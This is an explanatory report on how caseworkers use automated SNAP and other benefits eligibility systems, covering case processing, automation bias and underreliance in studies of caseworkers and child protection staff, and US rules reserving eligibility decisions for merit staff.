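# Training and quality control for caseworkers who use automated benefits eligibility systems

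## How a benefits case passes through the software and the caseworker

Public agencies that provide food, health, cash and unemployment benefits rely on software to work out who qualifies and for how much. The main software is the eligibility system, which stores each household's case, applies the program's rules and calculates the benefit. Caseworkers enter information into the system, interview applicants, read the results and are responsible for the decision. How well they do this depends on their training and on how the agency checks their work.

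The best-documented example is SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which helps roughly 36 million people in the United States buy food. The states run it, and the federal government has until now paid the full cost of the benefits. From October 2027, most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5 to 15% of that cost. This rate, which is overpayments plus underpayments as a share of all benefits, was 10.62% nationally in fiscal year 2025, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Many states are now buying software and retraining staff to prepare for the deadline.

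### From the application to the first payment

A household can apply for SNAP with only a name, an address and a signature, under the federal regulations in *Certification of Eligible Households*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). An eligible household should be able to use its benefits within 30 days of filing, or within seven if it qualifies for expedited service, according to *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program. Online applicants type in their own answers; otherwise a caseworker enters them from paper or a phone call. The eligibility system then opens a case record.

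The system stores whatever is entered, but deciding what to enter can take judgment. For example, the benefit depends on the household's size and combined income, so the caseworker has to determine who belongs to it. The regulations define a household as people who customarily buy food and prepare meals together. They also include some people whether or not they do this, such as spouses and anyone under 22 who lives with a parent. No database records who shares food this way, so the caseworker has to ask.

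Much of that asking happens in the interview, by phone or in person. eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements* allows only merit staff, meaning government employees with civil service status, to conduct it. USDA's *SNAP State Interview Toolkit* (2025) describes the eligibility worker filling gaps in the application, sorting out inconsistent answers, explaining the rules and listing the proof that the household must send. The regulations require the interviewer to "explore and resolve" whatever is unclear or incomplete, not just read the form back to the applicant. At this stage, the software mostly displays the application and stores the answers.

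The household then has at least 10 days to send documents such as pay stubs and a lease. According to the State of Connecticut's instructions, workers there give the household a form titled "Proofs We Need" with a due date. When the papers arrive, the eligibility system stores the images, and a caseworker reads them and enters the figures.

Income needs the most care here because the benefit depends on what the household will earn, and a pay stub shows only what it has earned. Under the regulations, the agency must use the past 30 days as an indicator, look further back if pay fluctuates, and not use past pay as a guide if a change has happened or is coming. It must also leave out income that is too uncertain to predict. A worker who sees overtime on two pay stubs has to decide whether it will happen again. If an employer refuses to cooperate and no other proof exists, the worker has to choose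 an amount based on the best information available.

Meanwhile, the eligibility system queries outside databases. Digital Government Hub's *Implementing Benefits Eligibility + Enrollment Systems* (2025), which draws on interviews with 24 officials in seven states, lists the common ones: Equifax's Work Number for jobs and wages, Social Security records, the SAVE system for immigration status, and PARIS and the National Accuracy Clearinghouse for finding people who receive benefits in more than one state. The software can show that a wage record and an application disagree, but the caseworker has to find out why, which may mean calling the employer.

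Once the data is in place, the system's rules engine applies fixed, written rules to produce an initial determination. A caseworker reviews it and makes the final determination. Some agencies add a pre-certification review, in which a second person checks the case before any money goes out. When the worker authorizes the case, the system triggers the payment and generates a notice. An approval notice lists the benefit amount, the start and end dates, and the household's right to a fair hearing. A denial notice must explain the reason.

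In practice, the sequence is messier. U.S. Digital Response, a nonprofit, worked with or interviewed eight states between September 2025 and February 2026. Its *SNAP Payment Accuracy Playbook* (2026) describes case processing as highly manual, with workers in those states commonly switching between more than a dozen systems, interfaces and manuals to finish one client's case.

### Changes and recertification

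Approval, or certification, lasts for a set period. The regulations require states to make this period as long as the household's circumstances allow, usually at least six months and no more than 12, or up to 24 if every adult is elderly or disabled.

The changes a household must report in the meantime depend on the reporting rules the state assigns to it. Households under "change reporting" must report a change of more than $150 in monthly income from October 2026 to September 2027, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2026), the annual memo of cost-of-living adjustments. Connecticut's workers describe a lighter duty to applicants, who must tell the agency if their income rises above 130% of the federal poverty level or if they have large gambling or lottery winnings. When a household reports a change, a caseworker enters it, asks for proof if the rules require it, and has the system recalculate.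 Some states also want software to detect unreported changes. Nevada plans continuous income checks that alert the agency when a household's income passes the SNAP limit, according to a press release from its software vendor, SAS (2026).

Near the end of the benefit period, the household applies again and most of the steps repeat. Under Louisiana's procedure, *SNAP Processing Redeterminations* (2024), the worker interviews the household and determines continued eligibility in the state's system, LITE. The household then receives an automated letter requesting any missing proof. If the household applies by the 15th of the last month and completes the required steps, the state must decide before the current period ends.

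### Four kinds of software

Four kinds of software are involved in processing a case, though people often refer to them all as "the system" or "the AI". They differ in how they work and in how many states have them.

Rules engines are the oldest and most established kind of automation in eligibility systems. They store a program's rules as code and always give the same answer for the same data. Most modernized systems depend on one, though Digital Government Hub also found rules running on decades-old COBOL mainframes and in automatically processed Excel sheets. Mistakes in translating the law into code produce wrong decisions. In 2023, systems in 29 states checked Medicaid and children's health insurance renewals by household when they should have checked each person, and hundreds of thousands of children wrongly lost coverage.

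Data matching, which is also routine, compares what the household reported with records in another database. The result is a lead for someone to follow up, because it can be wrong, out of date or about a different person.

Risk flags mark cases that are likely to contain an error, so that someone can check them again. They are spreading quickly, but many are simple. *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy* (Thorn, Baier and colleagues, 2025) found that 15 of 44 responding agencies used such a tool. Eight described theirs as written instructions or a checklist, and Kansas's is a Microsoft Word document that tells workers when to ask a supervisor for a second look. Only one state had used machine learning to develop its tool.

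In May and June 2026, the Urban Institute and APHSA, the association of state and local human services agencies, surveyed the states and heard from 39. APHSA's *State Strategies to Improve SNAP Payment Accuracy* reports that 16 states were using tools that flag high-risk cases and 15 more were considering them. In response to a separate question, 21 states said they used "predictive analytics" for what sounds like the same purpose, so the count depends on the wording. Nevada now receives monthly risk scores for its caseload from SAS, and West Virginia has bought the same product.

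AI tools that extract information from documents or answer policy questions are the newest group. APHSA's *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization*, a brief from November 2024, gives as typical examples text recognition that transcribes an uploaded form and a search tool that points a caseworker to the relevant section of the policy manual. In the 2026 survey, many agencies were still evaluating tools like these. In the same survey, 32 of 39 states said they were using or considering "AI or automation" to reduce errors, but that category is much broader than these tools. Other programs are trying AI tools for applicants. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* describes chatbots that answer Medicaid questions and a New Hampshire project with Google Gemini to make it simpler to start an unemployment claim.

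Some products fit more than one of these groups. Michigan's case review assistant, MiCARA, uses AI and rules-based indicators to look for inconsistencies before approval. A state official told legislators in March that it had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). The state has not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case.

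In SNAP, a person still has to make the eligibility decision. USDA has treated bots as non-merit staff, which bars them from interviewing applicants or determining eligibility. APHSA's *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization* (2025) reports that focus group organizers told SNAP recipients that program policy did not allow AI to make decisions. In Michigan, a department spokesperson told News From The States that eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions. The head of Washington State's social services agency said on TVW's *Inside Olympia* (2026) that the state's proposed pilot would pick out cases for human review but would not determine eligibility.

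Florida's plan is less clear about who corrects errors. Its legislature asked for a vendor capable of "identifying and correcting erroneous determinations" with machine learning, and the state signed a contract in September, according to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026).

### One household and two mistakes

The rules engine's arithmetic rarely causes errors in an ordinary SNAP case. An example with current figures for the 48 contiguous states shows why.

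A parent with two children earns $800 every two weeks at a main job and $500 a month at a second one. Rent and utilities come to $1,200 a month. Nobody in the home is elderly or disabled, and there are no child care costs to deduct. The calculation runs like this:

1. Convert the main job to a monthly figure. Two-weekly pay times 2.15 gives $1,720, and the second job brings gross income to $2,220. The limit for three people is $2,960, so the household passes.
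2. Subtract 20% of earnings, which leaves $1,776, and then the standard deduction of $217, which leaves $1,559.
3. Work out the shelter deduction. It is the part of housing costs above half of the remaining income, up to a cap of $769. Half of $1,559 is $779.50, so the deduction is $420.50.
4. Subtract it to get net income of $1,138.50, well under the limit of $2,277.
5. Take 30% of net income, round up to $342, and subtract that from the maximum benefit for three people, $808. The household receives $466 a month.

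Suppose the caseworker multiplies the two-weekly pay by 2. This is an easy mistake because most months have two paydays, but someone paid every two weeks receives 26 paychecks a year, not 24. The main job is then recorded as paying only $1,600 a month. Or suppose the caseworker converts the pay correctly but leaves out the second job, because the applicant forgot to mention it or the caseworker didn't ask.

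| | Correct entry | Pay × 2 | Second job missing | Both mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross monthly income | $2,220 | $2,100 | $1,720 | $1,600 |
| Shelter deduction | $420.50 | $468.50 | $620.50 | $668.50 |
| Net income | $1,138.50 | $994.50 | $538.50 | $394.50 |
| Monthly benefit | $466 | $509 | $646 | $689 |
| Overpayment | none | $43 | $180 | $223 |

The software has calculated the correct benefit for the income in each column, and $1,600 a month is an ordinary income for a family of three, so nothing on the results screen looks odd. Over a 12-month certification, the conversion error costs $516 and the missing job costs $2,160.

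For this household, each dollar of missing earnings raises the benefit by more than the formula's 30%. It lowers income after the 20% deduction by 80 cents and raises the shelter deduction by 40 cents, so net income falls by $1.20 and the benefit rises by 36 cents.

Multiplying by 2 can be correct, depending on the state, because the regulations let a state use the conversion from its own cash assistance program in place of 2.15. The Food Research & Action Center (FRAC), an anti-hunger group, cites Pennsylvania's handbook, which counts a month as four weeks, so $509 would be the correct benefit there. A caseworker who moves to another state can therefore make an error by following earlier training. Software can do the multiplication if the worker enters the amount and the pay schedule separately, but the same error occurs if the worker chooses "twice a month" when the stub shows "every two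 weeks".

The missing job is harder to catch. A data match may reveal it if the employer's payroll reaches one of the databases, and a risk flag may send the case to a second reader, but a cash job will probably be found only if someone asks about it. If the parent had the job at certification, the case was wrong from the first payment. If the job began two months later, a household under change reporting would have to report it, but a household under the lighter reporting duty would not, because $2,220 is still below the 130% line.

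Quality control (QC) is the official review of a random sample of cases. States carry out the review under federal rules and USDA verifies it, as Ballotpedia's *Implementation of Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program provisions* describes. It produces the state's payment error rate, which excludes errors below a set dollar threshold. Quality assurance (QA) is the agency's own checking of cases, before or after payment, to fix errors and coach the staff who made them.

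## How system output sways caseworkers' judgment

At almost every step of a case, caseworkers have software output to consider, such as a calculated benefit, a wage record that disagrees with the application, a risk flag or, in some agencies, a suggested answer to a policy question. Most of it is correct, and a worker who rechecked all of it would finish very few cases. Caseworkers therefore need to know which output to question. Experiments show that people often misjudge this, although some studies of staff at work have found better results.

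### Automation bias and underreliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system without enough checking. A person with this bias may make a commission error, which is following incorrect output despite evidence that contradicts it, or an omission error, which is failing to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a critique of rules that rely on people to catch a system's mistakes, uses both terms.

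Suppose the parent of two in the earlier example has left the $500-a-month second job and sent in a letter from the employer confirming this, but a wage database still lists the job. A caseworker who accepts the database record and disregards the letter makes a commission error, and the household receives $466 a month instead of $646.

Now suppose the parent still has the second job, is paid in cash and forgot to mention it. No database lists the job, so the system shows no discrepancy. A caseworker who takes this to mean there is nothing to ask about makes an omission error, and the household receives $646 when it should receive $466.

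Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring system output that is correct. For the same household, a risk flag might warn that the worker has entered two-weekly pay as twice-monthly pay. The worker sees two pay stubs for the month in the file, concludes that the flag is wrong and dismisses it. As a result, the household receives $43 a month too much. Setting aside a system's result or warning is called an override, and it is a mistake only if the system was right.

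One source of underreliance is algorithm aversion, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes as the tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong. People rely on a tool less after watching it repeat the same mistake. For example, a caseworker who has followed up ten false flags in a week may not read the next one carefully.

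Research on automation bias began largely in aviation. In the 1990s, psychologists including Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied how people work with automated aids like those in modern cockpits, and in 1999 they published *Does automation bias decision-making?* with Mark Burdick. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarize this work as showing that pilots tended to treat automated cues as a substitute for looking for information themselves. In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey linked the bias to complacency, the loss of vigilance that can set in when a system usually works. According to *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on who is responsible when organizations use algorithms, such mental shortcuts also make it easier for people to hand responsibility for the outcome to the system.

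Benefits work only partly resembles work in a cockpit. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a right answer that a person could in principle find. Research on algorithm aversion mostly concerns predictions of what people will do. A SNAP caseworker does both kinds of work, determining whether a parent has a second job and predicting whether the overtime on last month's pay stub will continue.

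### The Los Angeles experiment

The most direct evidence about benefits caseworkers comes from an experiment with a simulated chatbot. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers between May and July 2025 from nonprofits that help people in Los Angeles apply for benefits. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.) The caseworkers, who had about four years of experience on average, each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about CalFresh, California's version of SNAP.

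The questions were meant to be hard. The researchers used federal quality control data to identify mistakes that state agencies make, such as overlooking income or misapplying a deduction, and had GPT-4 draft questions about them. People who had worked as SNAP quality control auditors in two states then revised the drafts, and at least two of them confirmed each answer. Random guessing would have scored 20 to 25%.

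The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to answer without help. The other 94 saw a suggested answer beside every question. It appeared letter by letter, as if a chatbot were typing it, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance. They generated many answers with OpenAI's models, then chose the most helpful correct answer to each question and, for some questions, the most plausible wrong one. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%, so the results should stay useful as real chatbots improve.

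Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those with suggestions averaged 70%, and the gain depended on how good the suggestions were:

- With a chatbot that was 53 to 73% accurate, caseworkers scored 57%, a gain of 8 percentage points.
- With one that was 80 to 93% accurate, they scored 73%, a gain of 24 points.
- With one that was 96 to 100% accurate, they scored 76%, a gain of 27 points.

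Even poor suggestions helped on average. The questions were so difficult that a chatbot with 53% accuracy did slightly better than caseworkers working alone.

Caseworkers' scores rose with the chatbot's accuracy up to about 80%, then began to lag behind it. Someone who copied every suggestion from the best chatbots would have scored at least 96%, 20 points more than the caseworkers did. On hard questions, even caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored just 65%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute it to a lack of trust, though they did not test that explanation directly. The plateau's starting point is approximate because only five to eight people saw each accuracy level below 96%.

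Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. On the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants, caseworkers without help answered 38% correctly, while those who saw a wrong suggestion answered 18.5% correctly. The effect was largest on easy questions, as judged by the unaided group's performance, where accuracy fell from 75% to just under 30%. Evidently, many caseworkers who would have answered correctly on their own answered incorrectly after seeing a wrong suggestion.

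Caseworkers also did poorly on questions whose answer depended on the client's circumstances. For example, a client who is over 60 or disabled can deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, but other clients can't. Caseworkers got 33% of these questions right without help and 7% right when given a wrong suggestion. Each test had only four such questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the questions resemble a common situation in real cases, where a generally correct rule does not apply to a particular household.

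The caseworkers could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. After the test, they estimated how accurate the chatbot had been, and their estimates had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They agreed with its suggestions at similar rates whether it was accurate or not. Caseworkers who had often agreed with earlier suggestions were likely to agree again. Years of experience made little difference to their scores.

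Participants reported using about 70% of the suggestions. People who accept most suggestions, with little regard to which are right, will follow many wrong ones (automation bias) and reject many correct ones (underreliance). This helps explain how both errors could appear in the same group. Telling such people to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, would reduce one error and increase the other.

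Inattention does not seem to explain the effect of wrong suggestions. In the middle of the test, an attention check told participants to pick a particular answer that they would not otherwise choose, and 37% failed it. The main analysis includes these people because caseworkers are often distracted at work too, but the results hardly changed without them. Among participants who passed the check, wrong suggestions on easy questions cut accuracy from 79% to 24%, a larger fall than in the full group.

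The experiment has several limits for an agency that wants to apply it to its own staff:

- **The participants do not decide cases.** Nonprofit caseworkers help people apply, often for a dozen or more programs. The eligibility workers who approve or deny SNAP applications have more training in its rules.
- **The questions were multiple choice.** Nava, the company whose chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers inspired the study, saw its accuracy fall from 85% on multiple-choice questions to 76% on open-ended versions of them. Real questions from clients are open-ended.
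- **The suggestions were staged.** Nobody had to work out how to phrase a question to the chatbot, and the suggestions did not quote the policy manual, as Nava's real answers do.
- **Participants were on their own.** The researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other outside tools. At work, a caseworker who doubts an answer can look up the rule or ask a supervisor.

The experiment probably made the chatbot look more useful than it would be in an office, because its suggestions were well chosen and appeared without prompting. It probably also made wrong suggestions more harmful, because participants were asked not to look anything up. It could not detect omission errors, because every question in the treatment group came with a suggestion.

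### How accurate a tool must be before it helps

An agency considering such a tool needs to know how often the tool can be wrong before staff would do better without it. Gosciak and colleagues do not calculate this break-even point, but the calculation below derives it from their question-level results.

Suppose a share *p* of a tool's suggestions is correct. If *C* is caseworkers' accuracy after a correct suggestion and *W* their accuracy after a wrong one, then their average accuracy with the tool is:

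*p* × *C* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

The tool helps if this is higher than *N*, their accuracy with no suggestion. The two are equal when:

*p* = (*N* − *W*) ÷ (*C* − *W*)

For all 35 questions, this gives (38 − 18.5) ÷ (72.9 − 18.5) = 19.5 ÷ 54.4, or about 36%. The result varies widely by level of difficulty.

| | All 35 questions | Easy (4) | Medium (11) | Hard (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no suggestion | 38.0% | 75.0% | 53.9% | 22.4% |
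| Accuracy after a correct suggestion | 72.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% | 67.7% |
| Accuracy after a wrong suggestion | 18.5% | 29.7% | 22.2% | 13.2% |
| Break-even accuracy of the tool | 36% | 81% | 56% | 17% |

The inputs match the paper's chart of accuracy by type of suggestion, and the paper's regression results are within about a tenth of a point of the figures for all 35 questions. The average drop in accuracy from a wrong suggestion is 18 points in the paper's text but 19.5 in both the chart and the regression.

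The overall figure of 36% makes the tool look safer than it is, because 20 of the 35 questions were hard. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by about 45, so the tool has to be right more than four times for every time it is wrong to avoid reducing accuracy. On hard questions, a correct suggestion helps more than a wrong one hurts, because caseworkers' accuracy has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise.

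A tool that is 90% accurate at every level of difficulty would raise caseworkers' accuracy from 22% to 62% on hard questions, but only from 75% to 80% on easy ones. If the tool's accuracy on easy questions fell to 75%, it would make caseworkers less accurate on those questions while still looking very useful overall.

Gosciak and colleagues also estimated how caseworkers' scores on all 45 questions changed with the chatbot's accuracy, which allows a cross-check. Their estimates imply a break-even point of about 48%, just below the lowest accuracy they tested. A figure higher than 36% makes sense because the full test had a larger share of questions that caseworkers could answer by themselves.

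Several things could change these thresholds. The figure for easy questions comes from only four questions, so it could easily be inaccurate. The formula also assumes that people respond to a suggestion in the same way however accurate the tool is. In the experiment, agreement hardly changed with the tool's quality, but staff who use a tool for months may learn when it tends to be wrong. Finally, the formula counts every wrong answer equally, whereas in practice one mistake may cost a household $43 a month and another its whole benefit.

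The calculation suggests asking vendors for more than a single accuracy figure, because the same figure can be good for rare, difficult questions and poor for routine ones. If Nava's accuracy on easy questions is close to its average, its 85% is slightly above the threshold for those questions and its 76% on open-ended versions is slightly below. An agency would have to test the tool on questions its own staff already answer well, and it may find that they do better on those without suggestions.

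### Child protection workers and risk scores

Two child protection studies offer more encouraging evidence. In both, trained public employees used a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Their decisions affected real families, and they could consider information other than the score.

Since August 2016, child welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20. The score is a prediction, based on hundreds of pieces of data about a family, of how likely the children are to have further trouble. If the predicted risk that a child will end up in foster care is high enough, the screen also labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

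For some time after the launch, a technical fault gave the model wrong inputs. In many cases, it read a zero where the database held a record of past involvement with public services, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high. Because the county disclosed the problem, De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the scores for a sample of 11,802 referrals and compare them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done.

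The workers took the tool into account but did not follow it blindly. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that a correctly running tool would have given the mandatory label. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases. They investigated 66% of the cases that carried the label on screen, and 57% of those that carried it only because of the fault.

Caseworkers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. This seems to have been good judgment. Of the cases in this range that received a home visit, more than half of the under-scored ones went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

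The evidence that workers corrected the scores is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers clearly corrected for these only in the top band, and they still investigated 57% of the cases wrongly placed there, which is a lot. Most of the scoring errors were also small, so workers rarely saw a score that was far off. Still, they avoided some of both types of error in automation bias. They avoided many omission errors, where a low score might have led them to drop a serious case, and some commission errors.

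The second study, Grimon and Mills's *Better Together?* (2026), tested a similar tool in a randomized trial in a large Colorado county. The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children. Staff could see the score for some families, chosen at random. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports and could choose whether to consult the score. They consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

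Children whose scores were visible to the teams later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though the overall rate of investigation did not change. A broader index of harm, which combined several kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a modest effect that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The teams investigated more of the children at greater risk of harm, but not more of those with high scores. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation. The teams' meeting notes suggest that the score drew their attention to things it did not cover, such as who lived in the home and what had changed since the last report. From simulations, Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams probably did better with the score than the score would have done alone.

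Training may have helped. Before the trial, the workers went through examples of cases the score should not decide. A child with no history would get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the new report clearly alleges sexual abuse. A family with a long history would get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect.

The Colorado trial shows that staff can make good use of an informative score without always following it. The trial does not show whether they would notice a faulty score, because the one they used had no known fault. Evidence from Allegheny addresses that question, but without a randomized comparison.

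Outside the laboratory, giving a human the final say has not always prevented bad decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reports that police have shown automation bias, following incorrect algorithmic advice even when their job was to oversee the algorithm and nothing obliged them to follow it. Judges in the United States show underreliance. They often depart from algorithmic advice, but typically in ways that make their decisions worse.

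### Following advice about some people more than others

Staff may also follow a prediction when it fits a stereotype about the person and doubt it when it does not, a pattern called selective adherence. An agency could have a reasonable overall override rate and still have this problem.

Two linked experiments tested for automation bias and for a tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Neither experiment showed automation bias. The second also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

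These participants were judging teachers, not benefit claims, so the result may not transfer directly. But the same thing could plausibly happen in a benefits office. A caseworker might treat a risk flag on one family as confirmation of a suspicion, but look for an innocent explanation when the same flag appears on another, even if the flag is equally accurate for both.

The child protection studies found less cause for concern. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues saw no sign that workers' willingness to follow high scores differed by race in a way that would add to existing disparities. The investigation rate for high-scoring cases also did not vary with neighborhood poverty. In Colorado, teams that could see the score investigated low-scoring Black children at significantly lower rates than teams without it, and so treated them more like other low-scoring children. This finding is tentative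 because Black children made up only about 4% of the sample. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite less encouraging research on bail decisions, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Why the findings differ

The Los Angeles caseworkers were bad at spotting wrong output, while the child protection workers were fairly good at it. The studies differ in too many ways for anyone to prove why, but some explanations are more plausible than others.

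Whether a study finds automation bias may depend partly on who takes part and what they have to do. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments on AI advice and counted nine that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The four that did not find it all tested people with expertise in the field on tasks that resembled their jobs. A few studies found the bias in experts doing realistic work, but their evidence was much weaker. The counts are a rough guide, because the review's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten and the studies differed in other respects.

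On this account, the Los Angeles participants fall somewhere in the middle. They were professionals answering questions drawn from real SNAP errors, but on average they said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. They were also taking a test, so a wrong answer would harm no client. People who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly, according to later work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that *Computer Says No* cites. This may be part of why hotline workers looked past the score.

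The type of task is a less convincing explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues associate predictions about people with algorithm aversion, which would help explain why hotline workers did not simply follow the score. But Ziadeh and Knoche note that most studies that found automation bias also involved predictions, and they suggest that harder tasks lead people to rely on the tool.

Access to other evidence probably matters more. The hotline workers had the call and the county's records, so when the fault turned a family's history into zeros, a worker who opened the database could still see the real history. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only the question, the suggestion and their own memory. If they were unsure about a plausible suggestion, they had no way to check it.

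The form of the output may also have contributed. A score of 14 is only a number, so workers still have to look at the case to understand it. A chatbot's suggestion comes with reasons, and the researchers in Los Angeles deliberately chose the most plausible wrong ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether an explanation alongside the Allegheny score would have helped workers discover the fault or discouraged them from checking the original data, but they could not test this.

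The effects of training and experience are harder to separate. An experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with similar members of the public. The cadets changed their answers less often after seeing advice and responded more to evidence that the advice was reliable, such as error rates and testing. This could be due to their training or to the kind of person who goes to West Point. In Los Angeles, more years on the job did not noticeably improve scores, so experience alone is probably not enough.

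The Allegheny workers had learned to judge calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this experience may have been important and ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The same question applies to benefits agencies. Eligibility workers usually have the pay stubs, the lease and the applicant's own account to compare with the software's output, so they are closer to the hotline workers than to the people taking the test. But these sources are useful only if staff have time to read them and know what to look for.

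## What the law requires of staff and agencies

US law shapes the caseworker's role mainly by limiting who may decide a case, and few of its rules address how well that person should understand the software. Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom address competence more directly but leave agencies to work out how to prove it.

### Decisions reserved for merit staff

The rule that protected civil servants should decide benefit cases began with unemployment insurance. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to complaints in the 1930s that states were putting incompetent people in responsible jobs. In 1939, Congress required states to keep "personnel standards on a merit basis" for the program. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal civil service policy, later specified that states must hire and promote on ability, train and pay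 staff fairly, and protect them from partisan pressure. The training requirement is stated only in general terms.

Congress did not extend the merit staffing rule to SNAP until 1977, and then only to staff who certify applicants. The regulations reserve two tasks for merit staff, interviewing households and certifying them, with exceptions for some groups such as disaster victims. USDA has changed its policy on related tasks several times. In 2010, it reserved work involving client contact for merit staff. In 2017, it let other call center workers give people information about their cases, and in 2020 it let them, with its approval, screen callers for eligibility and explain what proof was missing.

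Under the Department of Labor's January 2021 letter to states, only state employees may advise unemployment insurance claimants on their eligibility, analyze facts to reach a determination, make the determination, or directly supervise people who do any of these. Contractors may enter data and maintain the computer systems as long as the work involves no discretion.

For Medicaid, a 2013 federal rule describes determining eligibility as an inherently governmental function that government agencies must perform. The rule's wording does not specify how much of the work an individual employee must do, which is the issue on which software causes the most trouble in the other two programs.

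### Where software blurs the line

The Labor Department's four activities seem to rule out most automation. A chatbot that tells claimants whether they qualify is giving advice, a tool that weighs evidence is analyzing facts, and automatic approval is a determination. But in its 2012 handbook, the department accepts that some states let software decide certain issues from a claimant's answers alone, provided the facts "lead to only one conclusion". That may be true when a claimant reports making no effort to find work. When a claimant was ill for two days of the week, an adjudicator may have to decide whether that person was available for work. Ho and colleagues think this distinction would be very difficult to enforce.

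The researchers also tested how far public chatbots already go in giving advice by asking five states' generative AI chatbots ten questions each about unemployment insurance. Of the 50 responses, 36 were correct, five were wrong (one from each chatbot), seven did not answer the question, and two could not be verified. Florida's chatbot wrongly told a hypothetical claimant that earnings of $7,000 were not more than $4,500. An agency employee who answered that question would have to be merit staff.

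In SNAP, the uncertainty concerns the phrase "final decision". A 2023 USDA-commissioned study of software bots concluded that a merit worker must make the final decision on every case, and that a bot may only "stage the case" by gathering and arranging information. On this reading, a worker who approves a case that a bot has assembled satisfies the rule, even after only a glance at it. Ho and colleagues point out that the regulation does not contain the words "final decision".

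The rule may also change. In March 2025, the Office of Personnel Management's *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025) revised the guidance on how states may staff these programs, leaving the choice to the state unless another law or regulation requires a particular method. SNAP's statute contains such a requirement, so this choice may not extend to certification. The question is under review, according to USDA's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a May memo. In the meantime, states can apply to test the use of non-merit staff for certification as a demonstration project.

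Congress could settle whether states may outsource certification. The House farm bill would let them, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). FRAC's *Senate Agriculture Committee Chair Releases Updated Farm Bill Proposal* reports that the Senate version also lets contractors do key eligibility work. FRAC opposes both, citing states where outsourcing led to delays, payment errors and wrongful denials. The House bill would bar contracts that explicitly reward delay or denial. But FRAC (2026) notes that the bill would also stop counting the use of contractors as a "major change", which states must report to USDA.

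### What a state must clear with USDA before it automates

USDA issued its current memo on AI in SNAP on February 24, 2025. It replaced *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2024), which has the same title and much of the same text. APHSA described the 2024 memo as requiring a waiver or a demonstration project for any use of AI. The 2025 memo still requires approval for AI, but it requires a waiver only for tools that would depart from the rules.

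| What the state plans | What it must do first |
|---|---|
| A bot for work the eligibility system or non-merit staff already do, or another use on USDA's list of accepted examples | Notify USDA of a major change |
| AI, or any other advanced automation not on the list | Get USDA's approval |
| Unlisted automation that departs from the SNAP regulations | Get a waiver |
| Unlisted automation that conflicts with the SNAP statute | Get a demonstration waiver, with a thorough evaluation and no added cost |

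USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists examples that show how much a bot may do by itself. Georgia's bot prepares some recertifications and flags mismatches, and a merit worker then reviews and recertifies the household. Illinois's bot processes a household's periodic report without a worker if nothing has changed. Texas's bot compares the caseload with death records and, when it finds a perfect match for someone who lives alone, sends the notice that benefits will end. The Illinois and Texas examples are hard to reconcile with the idea that a merit worker makes the final decision on every case, unless "case" excludes steps that require no judgment.

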